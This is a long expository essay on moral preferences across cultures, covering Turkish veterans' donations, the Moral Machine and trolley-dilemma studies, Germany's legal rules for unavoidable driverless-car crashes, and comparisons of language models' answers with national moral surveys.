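Turkey assigned exposure to conflict almost at random. It drafted nearly all healthy men and chose where they served by lottery. Between 1984 and 2011, about a quarter of the roughly 14 million conscripts went to bases in the south-east, where the army was fighting the PKK, a Kurdish separatist group.

For *The impact of exposure to armed conflict on altruistic and parochial preferences*, Kibris, Pickard and Uler surveyed veterans in peaceful provinces of western Turkey in 2019. They asked 1,283 of them to imagine having 2,500 lira, about $450, and to say how much they would donate to a needy family. Some men were told the family lived in Amasya, which is almost entirely Turkish, and others that it lived in Hakkari, which is nearly 90% Kurdish. Two randomly selected participants would have their decisions carried out with real money.

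Men who had served in the conflict zone gave the Kurdish family about 136 lira less than other veterans did (the average donation was 1,635 lira). They gave the Turkish family slightly more, but this difference could be due to chance. *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?*, another study of Turkish conscripts, likewise found more animosity towards minorities and more opposition to resolving conflict peacefully, but little evidence of greater cooperation.

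The lottery makes a causal conclusion much more credible. The army considered education and occupation when assigning men to branches, but among men with the same background and branch, chance largely determined who went to the south-east. Men who were sent there and men who were not were also similar in height, ethnicity, land ownership and other characteristics before deployment. Deaths are unlikely to have distorted the comparison much, since the army's roughly 7,500 casualties amount to about 0.2% of the men deployed there.

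Kibris and colleagues think earlier studies found more generosity towards insiders because war makes neighbours depend on each other for food and safety. The Turkish veterans had returned to peaceful provinces, where they did not depend on their neighbours in this way. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also differed in who counted as an insider. In Sierra Leone, insiders were people from the same village, whereas in Turkey they were a family in Amasya, who share little with most Turkish veterans except ethnicity. Civilians who survived an attack together may also form ties that conscripts serving far from home do not.

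Researchers can't tell from the lottery which part of deployment changed the men, because service in the south-east combined military life, fear, contact with Kurds and sometimes combat. Veterans who reported direct combat gave more to the Turkish family and less to the Kurdish one, while those deployed without combat showed no such pattern. But the lottery only assigned men to bases. Commanders may have chosen certain soldiers for dangerous patrols, so selection is again a problem when comparing men who did and didn't see combat.

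Researchers who study villagers have to assume that violence affected people within each village at random. They can test this partly by looking at people who were too young to have been community leaders when the war began, since attackers had less reason to target them. In the study of religious participation, the results held for people who were under 19 when the war began. It is harder to check whether people remember their exposure accurately. Barceló found that some effects on participation were larger when people reported their own exposure than when researchers used records or other outside sources, perhaps because active members of a community recall or recount their losses more readily.

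Comparing people who were more and less exposed to a war also can't measure effects the war had on everyone. If the fighting made all Turks more hostile to Kurds, the difference between the two groups of veterans would not include that change.

Donations are also only indirect evidence of moral judgement. A veteran who gives less to a Kurdish family may still believe that both families deserve equal help. Researchers could ask veterans from both groups to judge the stories about Grace, with a Turkish friend in some versions and a Kurdish friend in others. That would test whether deployment changes how much intention matters to veterans, and whether any change depends on the friend's ethnicity.

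## The Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars

If a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can't avoid everyone, the people who programmed it have in effect already decided whom it will hit. In June 2016 a team of researchers launched a website called the Moral Machine to ask the public whom such cars should spare. By December 2017 about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.6 million decisions on it. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. Two members of the team, Jonathan Schulz and Joseph Henrich, also worked on the study of the medieval Church's marriage rules.

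### Thirteen crashes per session

Visitors to the site see two pictures of the same crash. In one, the car continues straight and kills one group; in the other, it swerves and kills another. Visitors click on a picture to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, including a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

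A session consists of 13 crashes. Two crashes test each of six factors: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, younger or older, women or men, fit or overweight, and high or low social status. The remaining crash is entirely random. To isolate a factor, the site keeps other things equal where possible. In a crash about age, for example, both groups have the same number of people and the same mix of sexes.

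Three more factors vary at random in every crash: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether a group is inside the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. The nine factors allow about 26 million different crashes, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice. At the end, users see which characters they spared most and how their choices compare with everyone else's. They can then share the result with friends.

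### What the AMCE measures

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the change in the probability of being spared when one attribute of a character changes, averaged over all the others. Suppose a much simpler website showed only crashes between a child and a pensioner, and varied only whether the car had to swerve to save the child. If 90% of users save the child when that means going straight on, and 70% when it means swerving, the child's advantage is 80 percentage points in the first case (90 minus 10) and 40 in the second (70 minus 30). The average is 60 points, so the AMCE of being the child is 0.60.

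The real AMCE for age was 0.49. Users had to spare exactly one of the two groups, so this means they spared the younger group about three times in four. They had equally clear preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer. They also tended to save women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. The weakest preference was for letting the car stay on course (0.06), a split of about 53% to 47%.

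Because the crash scenarios were randomly generated, Awad and colleagues could also compare individual characters. The probability of being spared was 0.15 higher for a girl on her own than for a lone adult, and 0.16 lower for a cat. Criminals were spared less often than dogs but more often than cats.

An AMCE does not give the share of people who hold a preference. A value of 0.49 could mean that about three-quarters of users always save the young and the rest always save the old. It could also mean that 49% always save the young, while 51% ignore age and so save the young about half the time. A politician would want to know which is true.

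The size of an AMCE also depends on which crashes the site shows. In nearly all the crashes that test the effect of sex, for instance, users choose between women and men. Awad and colleagues explain that if they had given equal weight to crashes between similar groups, such as women against women, the effects of sex, age, fitness, status and species would have been about half as large. Even half of 0.49 is far more than 0.06, so age would still matter much more to users than whether the car swerves, but comparisons between factors with smaller gaps are less reliable.

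### Western, Eastern and Southern countries

To compare countries, the team calculated nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 users. They put the nine on a common scale, so that a factor with a wide spread would not dominate, and then grouped the countries using hierarchical clustering. This method starts with each country as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose combination adds the least internal variation. It produced a tree of countries, which the team divided into three large branches.

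The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, including Protestant, Catholic and Orthodox countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains most of Latin America, together with France and some of its territories and former colonies.

Users in Eastern countries had a much weaker preference for saving the young than users elsewhere, while those in Southern countries had a stronger one. Southern users also favoured women and fit people more, and had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. The three clusters of countries were similar in how much weight they gave to crossing legally and to being a pedestrian. These are differences of degree. For example, users in both Japan and Colombia tended to save a child over a pensioner, but the tendency was weaker in Japan.

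Nearly the same clusters appeared when the team used only answers from people who had looked at the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so the wording of the translations did not produce them. But the clusters match familiar cultural regions only loosely. When the team divided the tree into nine groups instead of three, Vietnam and Tunisia joined the United States and Britain, Brazil joined Russia and Poland, and France joined Hungary, Slovakia and Mongolia, a group that French influence can't explain. About 59% of countries belonged to the dominant cultural region in their group, well above what random grouping produces, but that leaves many exceptions.

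Awad and colleagues also had to choose the number of clusters and the method of merging. They tested several methods with two measures of fit. On each measure, some other method scored higher than the one they used when there were few clusters, although theirs did better with more clusters. It is safer to treat "Western", "Eastern" and "Southern" as a rough summary of a continuous spread than as three moral cultures.

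### Individualism, inequality and the rule of law

The team then checked whether a country's preferences go with its other characteristics. The table gives rank correlations.

| Characteristic of the country | Stronger preference for | Countries | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More individualistic culture | Sparing more lives | 87 | 0.50 |
| More individualistic culture | Sparing the young | 87 | 0.43 |
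| Stronger rule of law | Sparing people who cross legally | 122 | 0.30 |
| Higher income per person | Sparing people who cross legally | 110 | 0.34 |
| More economic inequality | Sparing people of higher status | 98 | 0.41 |
| Better health and survival of women relative to men | Sparing women | 104 | 0.29 |

Countries that are culturally further from the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, tended to have moral preferences further from those of Americans (a correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries).

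Awad and colleagues suggest that collectivist cultures have a weaker preference for sparing the young because they emphasise respect for older people. They also suggest that people who live under weak institutions may be more forgiving of someone who crosses on red because they often see rules broken. But the preference for sparing lawful pedestrians is only 3.4 percentage points stronger in countries whose rule-of-law score is one standard deviation higher.

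The correlation with inequality is harder to interpret. People who see rich and poor treated differently every day may come to accept it, or a society with weak egalitarian norms may tolerate both large income gaps and the sacrifice of the homeless man. The supplement to the Moral Machine paper gives another possible explanation. Richer people may be overrepresented among users, especially in unequal countries, and may be saving characters like themselves. In that case the correlation would reflect who visits the website in countries such as Brazil or South Africa rather than what people there generally think.

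These correlations also have the problem that Conley and Kelly found in studies of history, because neighbouring countries are not independent evidence. When studying cultural distance, the team controlled for physical distance from the United States and the relationship remained, but this doesn't adjust for the similarity of, say, Norway and Sweden to each other. In that analysis, cultural and physical distance together accounted for only about 18% of the variation between 65 countries.

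### How much personal religiosity matters

After a session, users could fill in a survey about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and 492,921 did. Awad and colleagues found that none of these characteristics had a sizeable effect on users' choices. Religiosity had one of the most notable effects, but the published article reports that users whose religiosity was one standard deviation higher were only 0.09% more inclined to spare humans over pets.

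The accepted manuscript of the same paper lists three effects that the published text leaves out. More religious users were less inclined to spare people crossing legally (0.08), more inclined to spare pedestrians over passengers (0.06) and less inclined to spare fit people (0.06).

The size of these effects is unclear. An effect of 0.09% would be less than one decision in a thousand. But the manuscript gives the figure for religiosity as 0.09, with no percentage sign, and the analysis predicts a choice coded as 0 or 1. On that scale, 0.09 would mean nine percentage points, which is a noticeable effect. The article's statement that all the effects were "below 0.1" fits either reading.

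The direction of the preferences is clearer, since the most religious quarter of users and the least religious quarter leaned the same way on all nine factors. Both groups favoured the child, for example, though perhaps not equally strongly. However, this comparison groups users by how religious they were, not by which religion they followed, so Catholics and Muslims could still differ more from each other than devout and lapsed Catholics do. Users also answered the questions about religion after judging the crashes, which may have influenced their answers.

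### The trolley problem in 42 countries

Whether a machine could follow one rule everywhere depends partly on how deep national differences go. Simpler cases are one way to test this. A sacrificial dilemma is an imagined case in which harming one person saves several others. The best known is the trolley problem, and from 2017 the Moral Machine website also offered three versions of it. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed 70,000 people's answers in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*.

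In every version, a runaway railway car is about to kill five people. In Switch, a man can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, so diverting the car saves them only because hitting the one person stops it. In Footbridge, the man has to push a large person off a bridge into the car's path. The death in Switch is a side effect of saving the five, whereas in Footbridge it is the means of saving them, and the man also has to use physical force on the victim. In Loop, he pushes no one, and people disagree about whether the death is intended.

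On average across countries, 81% of people accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The gap between Switch and Loop was small and similar in most places, while the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more.

Countries also differed in how often people accepted any sacrifice. Americans were among the most willing to accept one in the West, while people in China and Japan were among the least willing in Asia. Earlier studies that compared only these countries therefore probably exaggerated the difference between East and West.

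Awad and colleagues think the variation is partly explained by relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can make new friends and leave old ones. Other research has found that people who would sacrifice one person to save five seem less trustworthy. Where friendships are lifelong and hard to replace, people may have more to lose by holding this view, and may eventually stop considering it. Across 23 countries, relational mobility correlated with acceptance of the sacrifice at 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. The relationship held after controlling for individualism, national income and religiosity.

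The evidence is weaker than these numbers make it seem. The relationship came mostly from Asian countries, where correlations reached 0.95, but the reported p-values imply that there were only six of these countries. Twenty-three data points are also few for an analysis that controls for three other characteristics. The theory assumes that accepting the sacrifice makes people seem untrustworthy in Japan as well, but researchers had shown this only in Western societies, where relational mobility is high. The opposite prediction is also reasonable, because people who can easily change friends have to compete for them, and so may be more careful about seeming ruthless.

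The shared order is better established, and the team argues that it probably comes from basic features of human thinking rather than local norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that the team offers no evidence for this. A moral judgement can be universal because every society teaches it, and every society has reason to teach children not to push people off bridges. About three-quarters of survey respondents were men and about the same share were under 32, so the order is well established only for people who like this kind of website.

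### Pushing, intending and everyday wrongs

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) studied the same question without relying on the Moral Machine's visitors. They collected answers in 45 countries, grouped as Eastern, Southern and Western, to find out whether people everywhere object to personal force, meaning harm that someone inflicts with their own muscles.

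In one pair of stories, a workman with a heavy backpack stands on a footbridge above the trolley tracks. A bystander named Joe can push him off with a pole in one story, and press a switch that opens a trapdoor under him in the other. Either way, the workman dies and his body stops the trolley, so the stories differ mainly in whether Joe pushes him. Bago and colleagues asked people to say whether the act was acceptable, rate it from 1 to 9 and explain their answer. They also included questions such as whether the person was born on 30 February, to catch people who weren't reading.

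People in all three groups of countries objected more to pushing. Earlier American research had found that pushing seems especially bad when the victim's death is the means of saving the others. The evidence for this combined effect was inconclusive in Eastern and Southern countries and depended on which careless respondents the team excluded. According to the review *Beyond Trolleyology*, people in all 45 countries accepted the sacrifice more readily in the switch case than in the footbridge case, as did people in the 42-country study.

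Bago and colleagues found no strong link between individualism and judgements about killing one person to save five, although individualism was one of the best predictors of differences between countries in the Moral Machine. The two findings are compatible. The Moral Machine team compared countries, using individualism scores that came largely from surveys of IBM employees, and a pattern between countries need not appear between individuals. Choosing to save five pedestrians instead of two is also different from killing someone to save five. Still, Bago and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that individualism makes people more willing to sacrifice one person for many.

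Websites and university laboratories rarely reach people in remote societies. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which indigenous people in Papua's Yalimo valley had a weaker preference than Canadians for saving the greater number. Differences could therefore be larger in places that neither of the big studies covered.

People rarely face trolley dilemmas in real life, so *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* (Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues, 2021) used ordinary situations, such as lending money to a struggling musician. The researchers asked 25 people in Tehran to rate 150 short stories for harm, illegality, emotional intensity and other qualities. They looked for ratings that rise and fall together and compared the results with an earlier American study. In both countries the ratings formed three clusters: how far an act breaks norms,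 how deliberate and self-interested it is, and how much emotion it arouses.

The paper's title overstates what this comparison can show. Iranians could condemn every lie and affair far more harshly than Americans and still produce the same three clusters, because the clusters depend on which ratings go together, not on how high they are. This is close to the weakest form of measurement invariance, which doesn't justify comparing averages. The 25 participants were all university-educated and mostly worked in two hospitals. A panel had also excluded four stories as incompatible with Iranian culture, which removed some of the cases where the countries were most likely to differ.

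Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest that religion may explain why harm and benefit to others were less closely tied to social norms in Iran. They suggest that believers may avoid harming people because of God and the afterlife. They did not test this explanation, but they propose adding a question about religious violations.

### Who played, and what they could choose

The most obvious objection to the Moral Machine is that its users were self-selected. About 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues reply that preferences correlate with known cultural and economic differences, which would be unlikely if the answers were mostly noise. This is a good response to concerns about noise, but it is less convincing about bias because rich users in unequal countries, for example, may have been overrepresented.

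The researchers also reweighted the American answers to match census data on age, sex, income and education. The direction and order of the preferences stayed the same, except for the weak preference for pedestrians. Reweighting works only if players think like non-players of the same age, sex, income and education, and the team did not reweight answers from other countries. They add that their users resemble the people most likely to buy self-driving cars, but the cars will also affect people who never own one.

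The second objection is that users had to choose which group to spare, so they could not say that a car should never consider a person's sex or wealth. Bigman and Gray, in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), gave people the option of treating both groups equally, and most preferred it to choosing by features such as sex or social status. Defenders can reply that Moral Machine users could still ignore these features by following a simple rule, such as always letting the car go straight on. Because the site placed the groups at random, such users would pull the AMCEs for age, sex and status towards zero, yet the AMCE for age still reached 0.49.

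That defence is only partly convincing. Drawing attention to a character's briefcase or body size suggests that these things matter, and few users would have realised that they could vote for equality by choosing to go straight on. The forced answers are best understood as tie-breakers. They indicate which group people would save if the car had to discriminate, but they can't establish that people want it to.

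The crashes also involve no uncertainty. Every character is definitely a child or an executive, and definitely dies or survives. Awad and colleagues accept that this is technologically unrealistic, but say that adding uncertainty would have made the experiment unmanageable. A real car would more often have to decide how to distribute risk between people. A person who would save a child over a pensioner might not want a car to swerve towards the pensioner to avoid a small figure that is 60% likely to be a child. In the accepted manuscript, Awad and colleagues also warn that preferences may change once self-driving cars have killed real people named in the news.

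### From popular preferences to rules for cars

Even perfect data on what people want would not settle what a car should do. Awad and colleagues agree that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy". They argue for consulting the public partly because people who find the rules repugnant won't buy the cars or tolerate them on the roads, and lives that safer cars could have saved will be lost. They also warn that officials who give children no special protection would have to answer a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. Germany's ethics commission took that position in 2017, when it rejected any distinction by age or other personal features.

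This argument supports finding out what people think and explaining decisions to them, but not copying their preferences into software. Yet Awad and colleagues also look forward to machines that, "unlike humans, unerringly follow these moral preferences". Users preferred to save executives over homeless people, so a car that unerringly followed their preferences would put homeless people in more danger because others think less of them. In the supplement, Awad and colleagues say they do not endorse valuing some people above others, and warn that in unequal countries cars might protect their wealthy owners by putting other people at greater risk.

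Most people would probably keep the preferences that seem defensible, such as saving more lives, and discard those based on wealth or weight. Discarding them requires a principle, such as the equal worth of persons. Unpopularity can't be the reason, since both kinds of preference came from the same users' choices. Anyone who accepts that principle then has to decide whether it also rules out favouring the young. Some philosophers think it does. Others reply that everyone is young once, so a rule that favours the young treats people equally over a whole life, unlike a rule that favours the rich.

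National differences make the problem harder. France is in the Southern cluster and Germany in the Western one, so a car that followed local preferences would favour a child over a pensioner more strongly in Strasbourg than a few kilometres away across the Rhine. A pensioner who crossed the bridge to go shopping would be safer on the German side, though she seems to have done nothing to deserve the difference. Researchers now use the same data to assess how language models answer these dilemmas, but agreeing with the average participant is equally poor evidence that a model's answer is right.

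## Germany's rules for unavoidable crashes

A 2021 German law bans driverless cars from using age to decide whom to spare in an unavoidable crash, although most Moral Machine users wanted cars to spare a child over a pensioner. The reasoning behind the ban goes back to Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, and to a court ruling about hijacked aircraft.

### The hijacked aircraft

The Basic Law opens by declaring human dignity inviolable, and it also protects the right to life. Parliament can pass laws that limit the right to life, but not laws that violate human dignity.

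In 2005 the German parliament passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane if the hijackers meant to kill people with it and nothing else would stop them. The law followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an incident in 2003, when an armed man circled over Frankfurt in a hijacked light aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank.

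The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared this power void, partly because the Basic Law does not let the armed forces use military weapons in disaster relief. The judges also held that the power violated the passengers' dignity. The passengers can neither escape nor influence what happens, so a state that kills them to save others treats them as "mere objects" of its rescue operation.

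Defenders of the law had argued that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The judges replied that life and dignity deserve the same protection however long a person has left, and that officials on the ground could rarely be sure the passengers were doomed. The judges agreed with defenders that the state has a duty to protect the people below, but held that it may do so only by constitutional means.

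If passengers with minutes to live have the same claim to protection as anyone else, as the judges' first reply holds, then a pensioner in a car crash presumably has as strong a claim as a child, even though she has fewer years left. The judges didn't discuss such a case, however, and they didn't rule out all killing by the state. They saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane with only attackers on board, who created the danger and could end it by turning back. They also left open whether criminal law should punish someone who shot down a passenger plane without legal authority. The ruling concerns what legislators may authorise in advance, so it is relevant to self-driving cars, whose programmers also decide in advance.

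### The Ethics Commission

In 2016 the transport minister appointed a commission to write ethical guidelines for self-driving cars. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The chair, Udo Di Fabio, was a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, but he was not one of the eight judges who signed the aircraft ruling.

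The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules. Rule 7 puts human life before animals and property, so a car should hit a dog or a parked van if this prevents injury to a person. The commission recognised that property damage can also endanger people, for example by cutting off a city's electricity, but it preferred a simple rule that engineers could already implement.

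Rule 9 covers crashes in which the car will hurt someone whatever it does. It prohibits any distinction by "personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, which means accepting one person's death to save others. However, "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". People who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't, so a car should not, for instance, save its passengers by swerving into someone on the pavement.

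The commission prohibits offsetting victims against one another but lets cars reduce the number of injuries. It defends this apparent contradiction by comparing the policy to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but reduces everyone's risk before anyone knows who those few will be. Suppose a car will have to hit either one person or two, and none of the three knows which group she will be in. Each has a one-in-three chance of being hit if cars always spare the larger group and a one-in-two chance if they choose at random, so all three have reason to want cars that spare the larger group.

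Passengers on a hijacked plane are in a different position, because everyone knows who they are before the minister decides. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, draws this distinction in *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*, an interview with the Technical University of Munich. He adds that the severity of injuries matters as well as the number of people hurt, so a car shouldn't kill one person to avoid grazing several.

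The vaccination argument works only if the programming reduces everyone's risk equally, which the commission set as a condition. Someone who usually cycles alone will nearly always be in the smaller group and would be safer if cars chose at random.

The commission did not fully accept the argument either. It insisted that a car must never sacrifice one person to save several, but thought the car might have to hit as few people as possible if all of them were already in danger. The members could not agree on this point and recommended further study.

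In Rule 8, the commission warns against copying the law on human drivers. In Germany, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but is not necessarily culpable. In 1951 the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car from a full passenger train, killing three workers. Welzel thought the official was not culpable. Courts reach such verdicts afterwards, about one person in one emergency, and the commission doubted that anyone could turn them into general instructions for a machine.

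### Section 1e of the 2021 Act

Parliament made part of this binding with the Act on Autonomous Driving, which added Section 1e to the Road Traffic Act in July 2021. Every driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- It must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If some harm is unavoidable, it must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority.
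- If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

The last condition applies only when danger to life is already unavoidable, so a car may still recognise children and slow down for them.

Germany's federal government explained these conditions in its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). The government said any rule for such dilemmas must respect human dignity and the right to life, and it repeated the commission's examples of personal characteristics, such as age and gender.

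However, the Act does not include the commission's ban on offsetting victims, and it has no explicit rule on whether a car should hit one person instead of two. A Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first, but a 2022 decree now forbids a car to rank the safety of people outside it below that of its passengers.

### One child or two elderly people

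Suppose a driverless taxi must hit either one child or two people in their eighties, and anyone it hits will die. Rule 7 doesn't settle the choice, because both options kill people. Rule 9 rules out considering their ages, so the only difference left is how many people would die.

The commission's recommendation would then depend on who was already in danger. If the taxi is sliding towards all three and can avoid either the elderly pair or the child, but not both, some members would want it to spare the pair, and the child would die. If it is heading for the pair while the child stands safely on the pavement, swerving would sacrifice the child to save them. The ban on offsetting rules this out, so the taxi should brake as hard as it can and stay on course. Both answers would be the same if the lone person were 80 and the other two were children.

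Here, Moral Machine users' preference for saving the young conflicts with their preference for saving more lives. The two preferences were about equally strong, so the published figures don't show which side most users would save. Age would still matter to them, because they would have much less reason to save the lone person if that person were another pensioner instead of a child. A German car would have to behave the same way in either case.

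| The car must hit | Moral Machine users' preference | Ethics Commission | 2021 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog or a pensioner | Save the pensioner | Save the pensioner | Save the pensioner |
| One child or one pensioner | Save the child | Ignore age | Ignore age |
| One adult or two adults | Save the two | Members disagreed | No explicit rule |
| One child or two pensioners | Unclear | Ignore age; members disagreed about numbers | Ignore age; no explicit rule about numbers |

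German law conflicts most directly with users' preferences when the same number of people are at risk either way, because the Act forbids a car to consider age and doesn't provide another way to choose.

### The memory of Nazi crimes

Germany's past may explain these rules, which forbid machines to rank people by their physical or mental constitution. The Nazi state murdered disabled people whose lives it considered worthless.

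The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. The drafters of the Basic Law wrote the dignity clause within four years of the end of Nazi rule, and historians commonly see it as a response to Nazi crimes. The later steps are well documented. The Federal Constitutional Court applied the clause to hijacked aircraft, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving cited that ruling, and the government cited both the clause and the commission in its bill.

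However, Nazi crimes do not appear in the court's abridged English version of the ruling, in the commission's reasons for its crash rules or in the government's reasons for Section 1e. The commission refers instead to humanism and Kantian ethics. It is therefore an inference that the memory of Nazi crimes influenced the people who wrote the rules for cars.

Immanuel Kant argued in the eighteenth century that we must not treat people merely as means, and his influence on German lawyers might have led to similar rules even without the Nazi past. In 2022 the European Union adopted almost the same ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. Germany's example may have influenced the EU, but governments of countries with very different histories could evidently accept the ban. The strict refusal to offset lives is more distinctively German, but parliament left it out of the Act.

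### Who decides whether numbers count?

Legal critics object that the Act leaves the hardest cases to manufacturers. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, point out that the Act doesn't define "personal characteristics". It is therefore unclear whether a car that must hit one of two pedestrians may take into account that one of them is crossing illegally. Kriebitz et al. think the Act plausibly follows Kant and the Constitutional Court in refusing to offset one life against another, but they want parliament to say so clearly, because companies lack the moral legitimacy to decide.

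The government had already replied in its bill that no legislator can foresee every dilemma, so a list of specific cases would have gaps and general rules are more suitable. This is a good argument against a long list, but not against a rule about the number of people at risk. Parliament dealt with personal characteristics in one general sentence and could have done the same for numbers. Without such a rule, one manufacturer could interpret the duty to reduce harm as an instruction to spare the larger group, while another could decide that the constitution forbids this.

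Some critics also argue that European human rights law favours saving the greater number. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights interprets this as requiring governments to take reasonable precautions against deadly risks. If a government requires cars to hit the smaller group, it shares responsibility for those deaths. But if it forbids this, or requires a random choice, more people will die overall, and critics conclude that it needs to justify those extra deaths too.

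They also consider the aircraft ruling a poor guide to traffic, because shooting down a plane almost certainly kills particular people, whereas a car's software compares risks of injury. The European court has sometimes accepted such risks. It accepted Russia's decision to use gas to end the siege of a Moscow theatre in 2002, although the gas endangered the hostages, because they had a real chance of survival. But the gas was also meant to save the hostages, whereas swerving into a bystander does not help the bystander.

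Defenders of the German position can reply that Article 2 probably neither requires nor forbids cars to save the greater number. The European court has not ruled on crash software, and it gives governments some discretion over difficult moral questions. Most German legal scholars think the dignity clause forbids offsetting lives, and the Constitutional Court held in 2006 that the duty to protect some people doesn't justify violating the dignity of others. The European argument therefore gives Germany a reason to reconsider its position but doesn't show that the position is unlawful.

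Other legal systems leave more undecided. Arizona's 2021 law requires driverless cars to obey traffic laws and to reduce the risk of a crash if their driving system fails, but it contains no rule about whom to spare, so it would not stop a manufacturer from programming a car to favour children or its own passengers. Austria's constitution has no explicit dignity clause like Germany's, and legal scholars there disagree about whether cars may save the greater number of people.

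### Few driverless cars in 2026

Section 1e remains in force, but it has had little practical effect so far. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), found that in April 2026 no car in Germany had a permit to operate without a human driver, even within a limited area. The authorities had approved about 250 vehicles for tests of automated driving, some of which still relied on a driver as backup. Manufacturers can also seek approval under EU rules, but only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. A bill from January 2026 would change the law's terminology for cars that still need a driver.

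German law already permits robotaxis in principle (Kizilirmak, *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, 2026), but the government's own evaluation found progress disappointing (*Verkehrsministerium sieht erhebliche Hürden für autonomes Fahren*, 2026). UN members have agreed on future approval rules that require self-driving cars to be at least as safe as human drivers (Autohaus, *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*).

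The American company Waymo, which already runs driverless taxis in Arizona, plans to open a service to the public in Munich by the end of 2027, according to WinFuture's *Waymo bestätigt Expansion nach München* (2026). Whether it seeks German or European approval, it will have to ensure that its cars don't weigh lives by personal characteristics. Neither set of rules explicitly settles whether the cars should hit one person to avoid hitting two.

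## Language models compared with moral surveys of countries

People ask chatbots about divorce, abortion and ageing parents, and the same chatbot may answer them in Lagos, Berlin and Osaka. Researchers have therefore put survey questions to language models and compared the answers with those of national populations. Some tests measure how well a model predicts opinion in a particular country, while others measure the opinion it gives when no country is mentioned. A model could predict Nigerian opinion accurately and still give Nigerian users the moral opinions of a liberal American.

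### From a survey question to a score

A researcher can ask a chatbot to rate, on the World Values Survey's ten-point scale, how justifiable people in Egypt consider divorce. Older models could only continue a text, so researchers used the probabilities the models gave to words. If a model gave "In Egypt, divorce is always justifiable" a higher probability than the same sentence with "never", its score for divorce in Egypt was positive. Researchers repeated this with other pairs, such as "right" and "wrong", and averaged the results.

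Many studies then calculate the correlation between the model's scores and the countries' average ratings. Others measure the distance between the model's answer and the full spread of people's answers. If 62% of a country's respondents answer yes and 38% answer no, a model that answers yes has a distance of 0.38, the share of respondents who disagree with it. A single answer can therefore have a distance of zero only if every respondent gives that answer.

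Correlations can be misleading. Suppose a model has to predict the average rating of divorce in three countries:

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey average | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Model's prediction | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The correlation is 1 because the predictions rise in step with the survey averages. But the model puts the strictest and most permissive countries 2 points apart when they are actually 6 points apart, a narrowing that researchers call compression. Someone who relied on the model would expect people in country A to be much more tolerant of divorce than they are.

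Most studies also combine several topics in one correlation, which makes a high figure easier to get. Suppose people in all three countries give stealing an average of 2, and the model predicts 2 for stealing and 6 for divorce in every country. The model makes no distinction between the countries, but the correlation across the six combinations of country and topic is still about 0.65 because the model reflects that people condemn stealing more than divorce.

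### English-language models in 2023

Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, tested models trained almost entirely on English text. GPT-3, the largest, gave scores that correlated at 0.85 with English speakers' moral ratings. The correlation with the World Values Survey's averages for 19 topics in 55 countries was only 0.35 or 0.41, depending on how they questioned the model. Part of the drop may be because the English ratings included easy cases such as killing people, while the survey covers more divisive topics.

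GPT-3's errors differed by region. It overestimated how acceptable people in poorer and non-Western countries found wife-beating and political violence. In rich Western countries, it underestimated acceptance of homosexuality and divorce. Ramezani and Xu warn that the first kind of error could lead a model to produce stereotypes.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, a smaller model, by training it further on survey answers written as sentences about what "a person in" a given country believes. Its correlation with the World Values Survey rose from 0.27 to 0.83 on combinations of country and topic that were missing from the training examples. For countries that were missing altogether, it rose from 0.23 to 0.76, but the model could have achieved much of this gain by learning which acts people condemn nearly everywhere. The rise was smaller for missing topics, from 0.29 to 0.51. Fine-tuning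 also lowered the model's correlation with English speakers' ratings from 0.80 to about 0.71.

### Compression and correlation in the 2025 studies

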